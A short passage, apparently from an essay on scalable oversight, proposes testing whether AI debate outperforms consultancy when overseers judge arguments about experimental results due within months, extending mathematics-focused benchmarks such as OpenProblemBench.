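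Even attempts to extend tests beyond mathematics tend to stay close to it. *OpenProblemBench* includes theoretical physics, but only problems with checkable solutions, which limited the physics to a mathematically intensive part of the subject. A more direct test of transfer would use experiments whose results are due within a few months. Overseers would read AI arguments about what the measurement will show, give a probability and wait for the data, as they wait for a proof. If debate beat consultancy by a similar margin on conjectures and on measurements, overseers would have some reason to rely on debate for questions that neither a proof nor an experiment is likely to settle soon.
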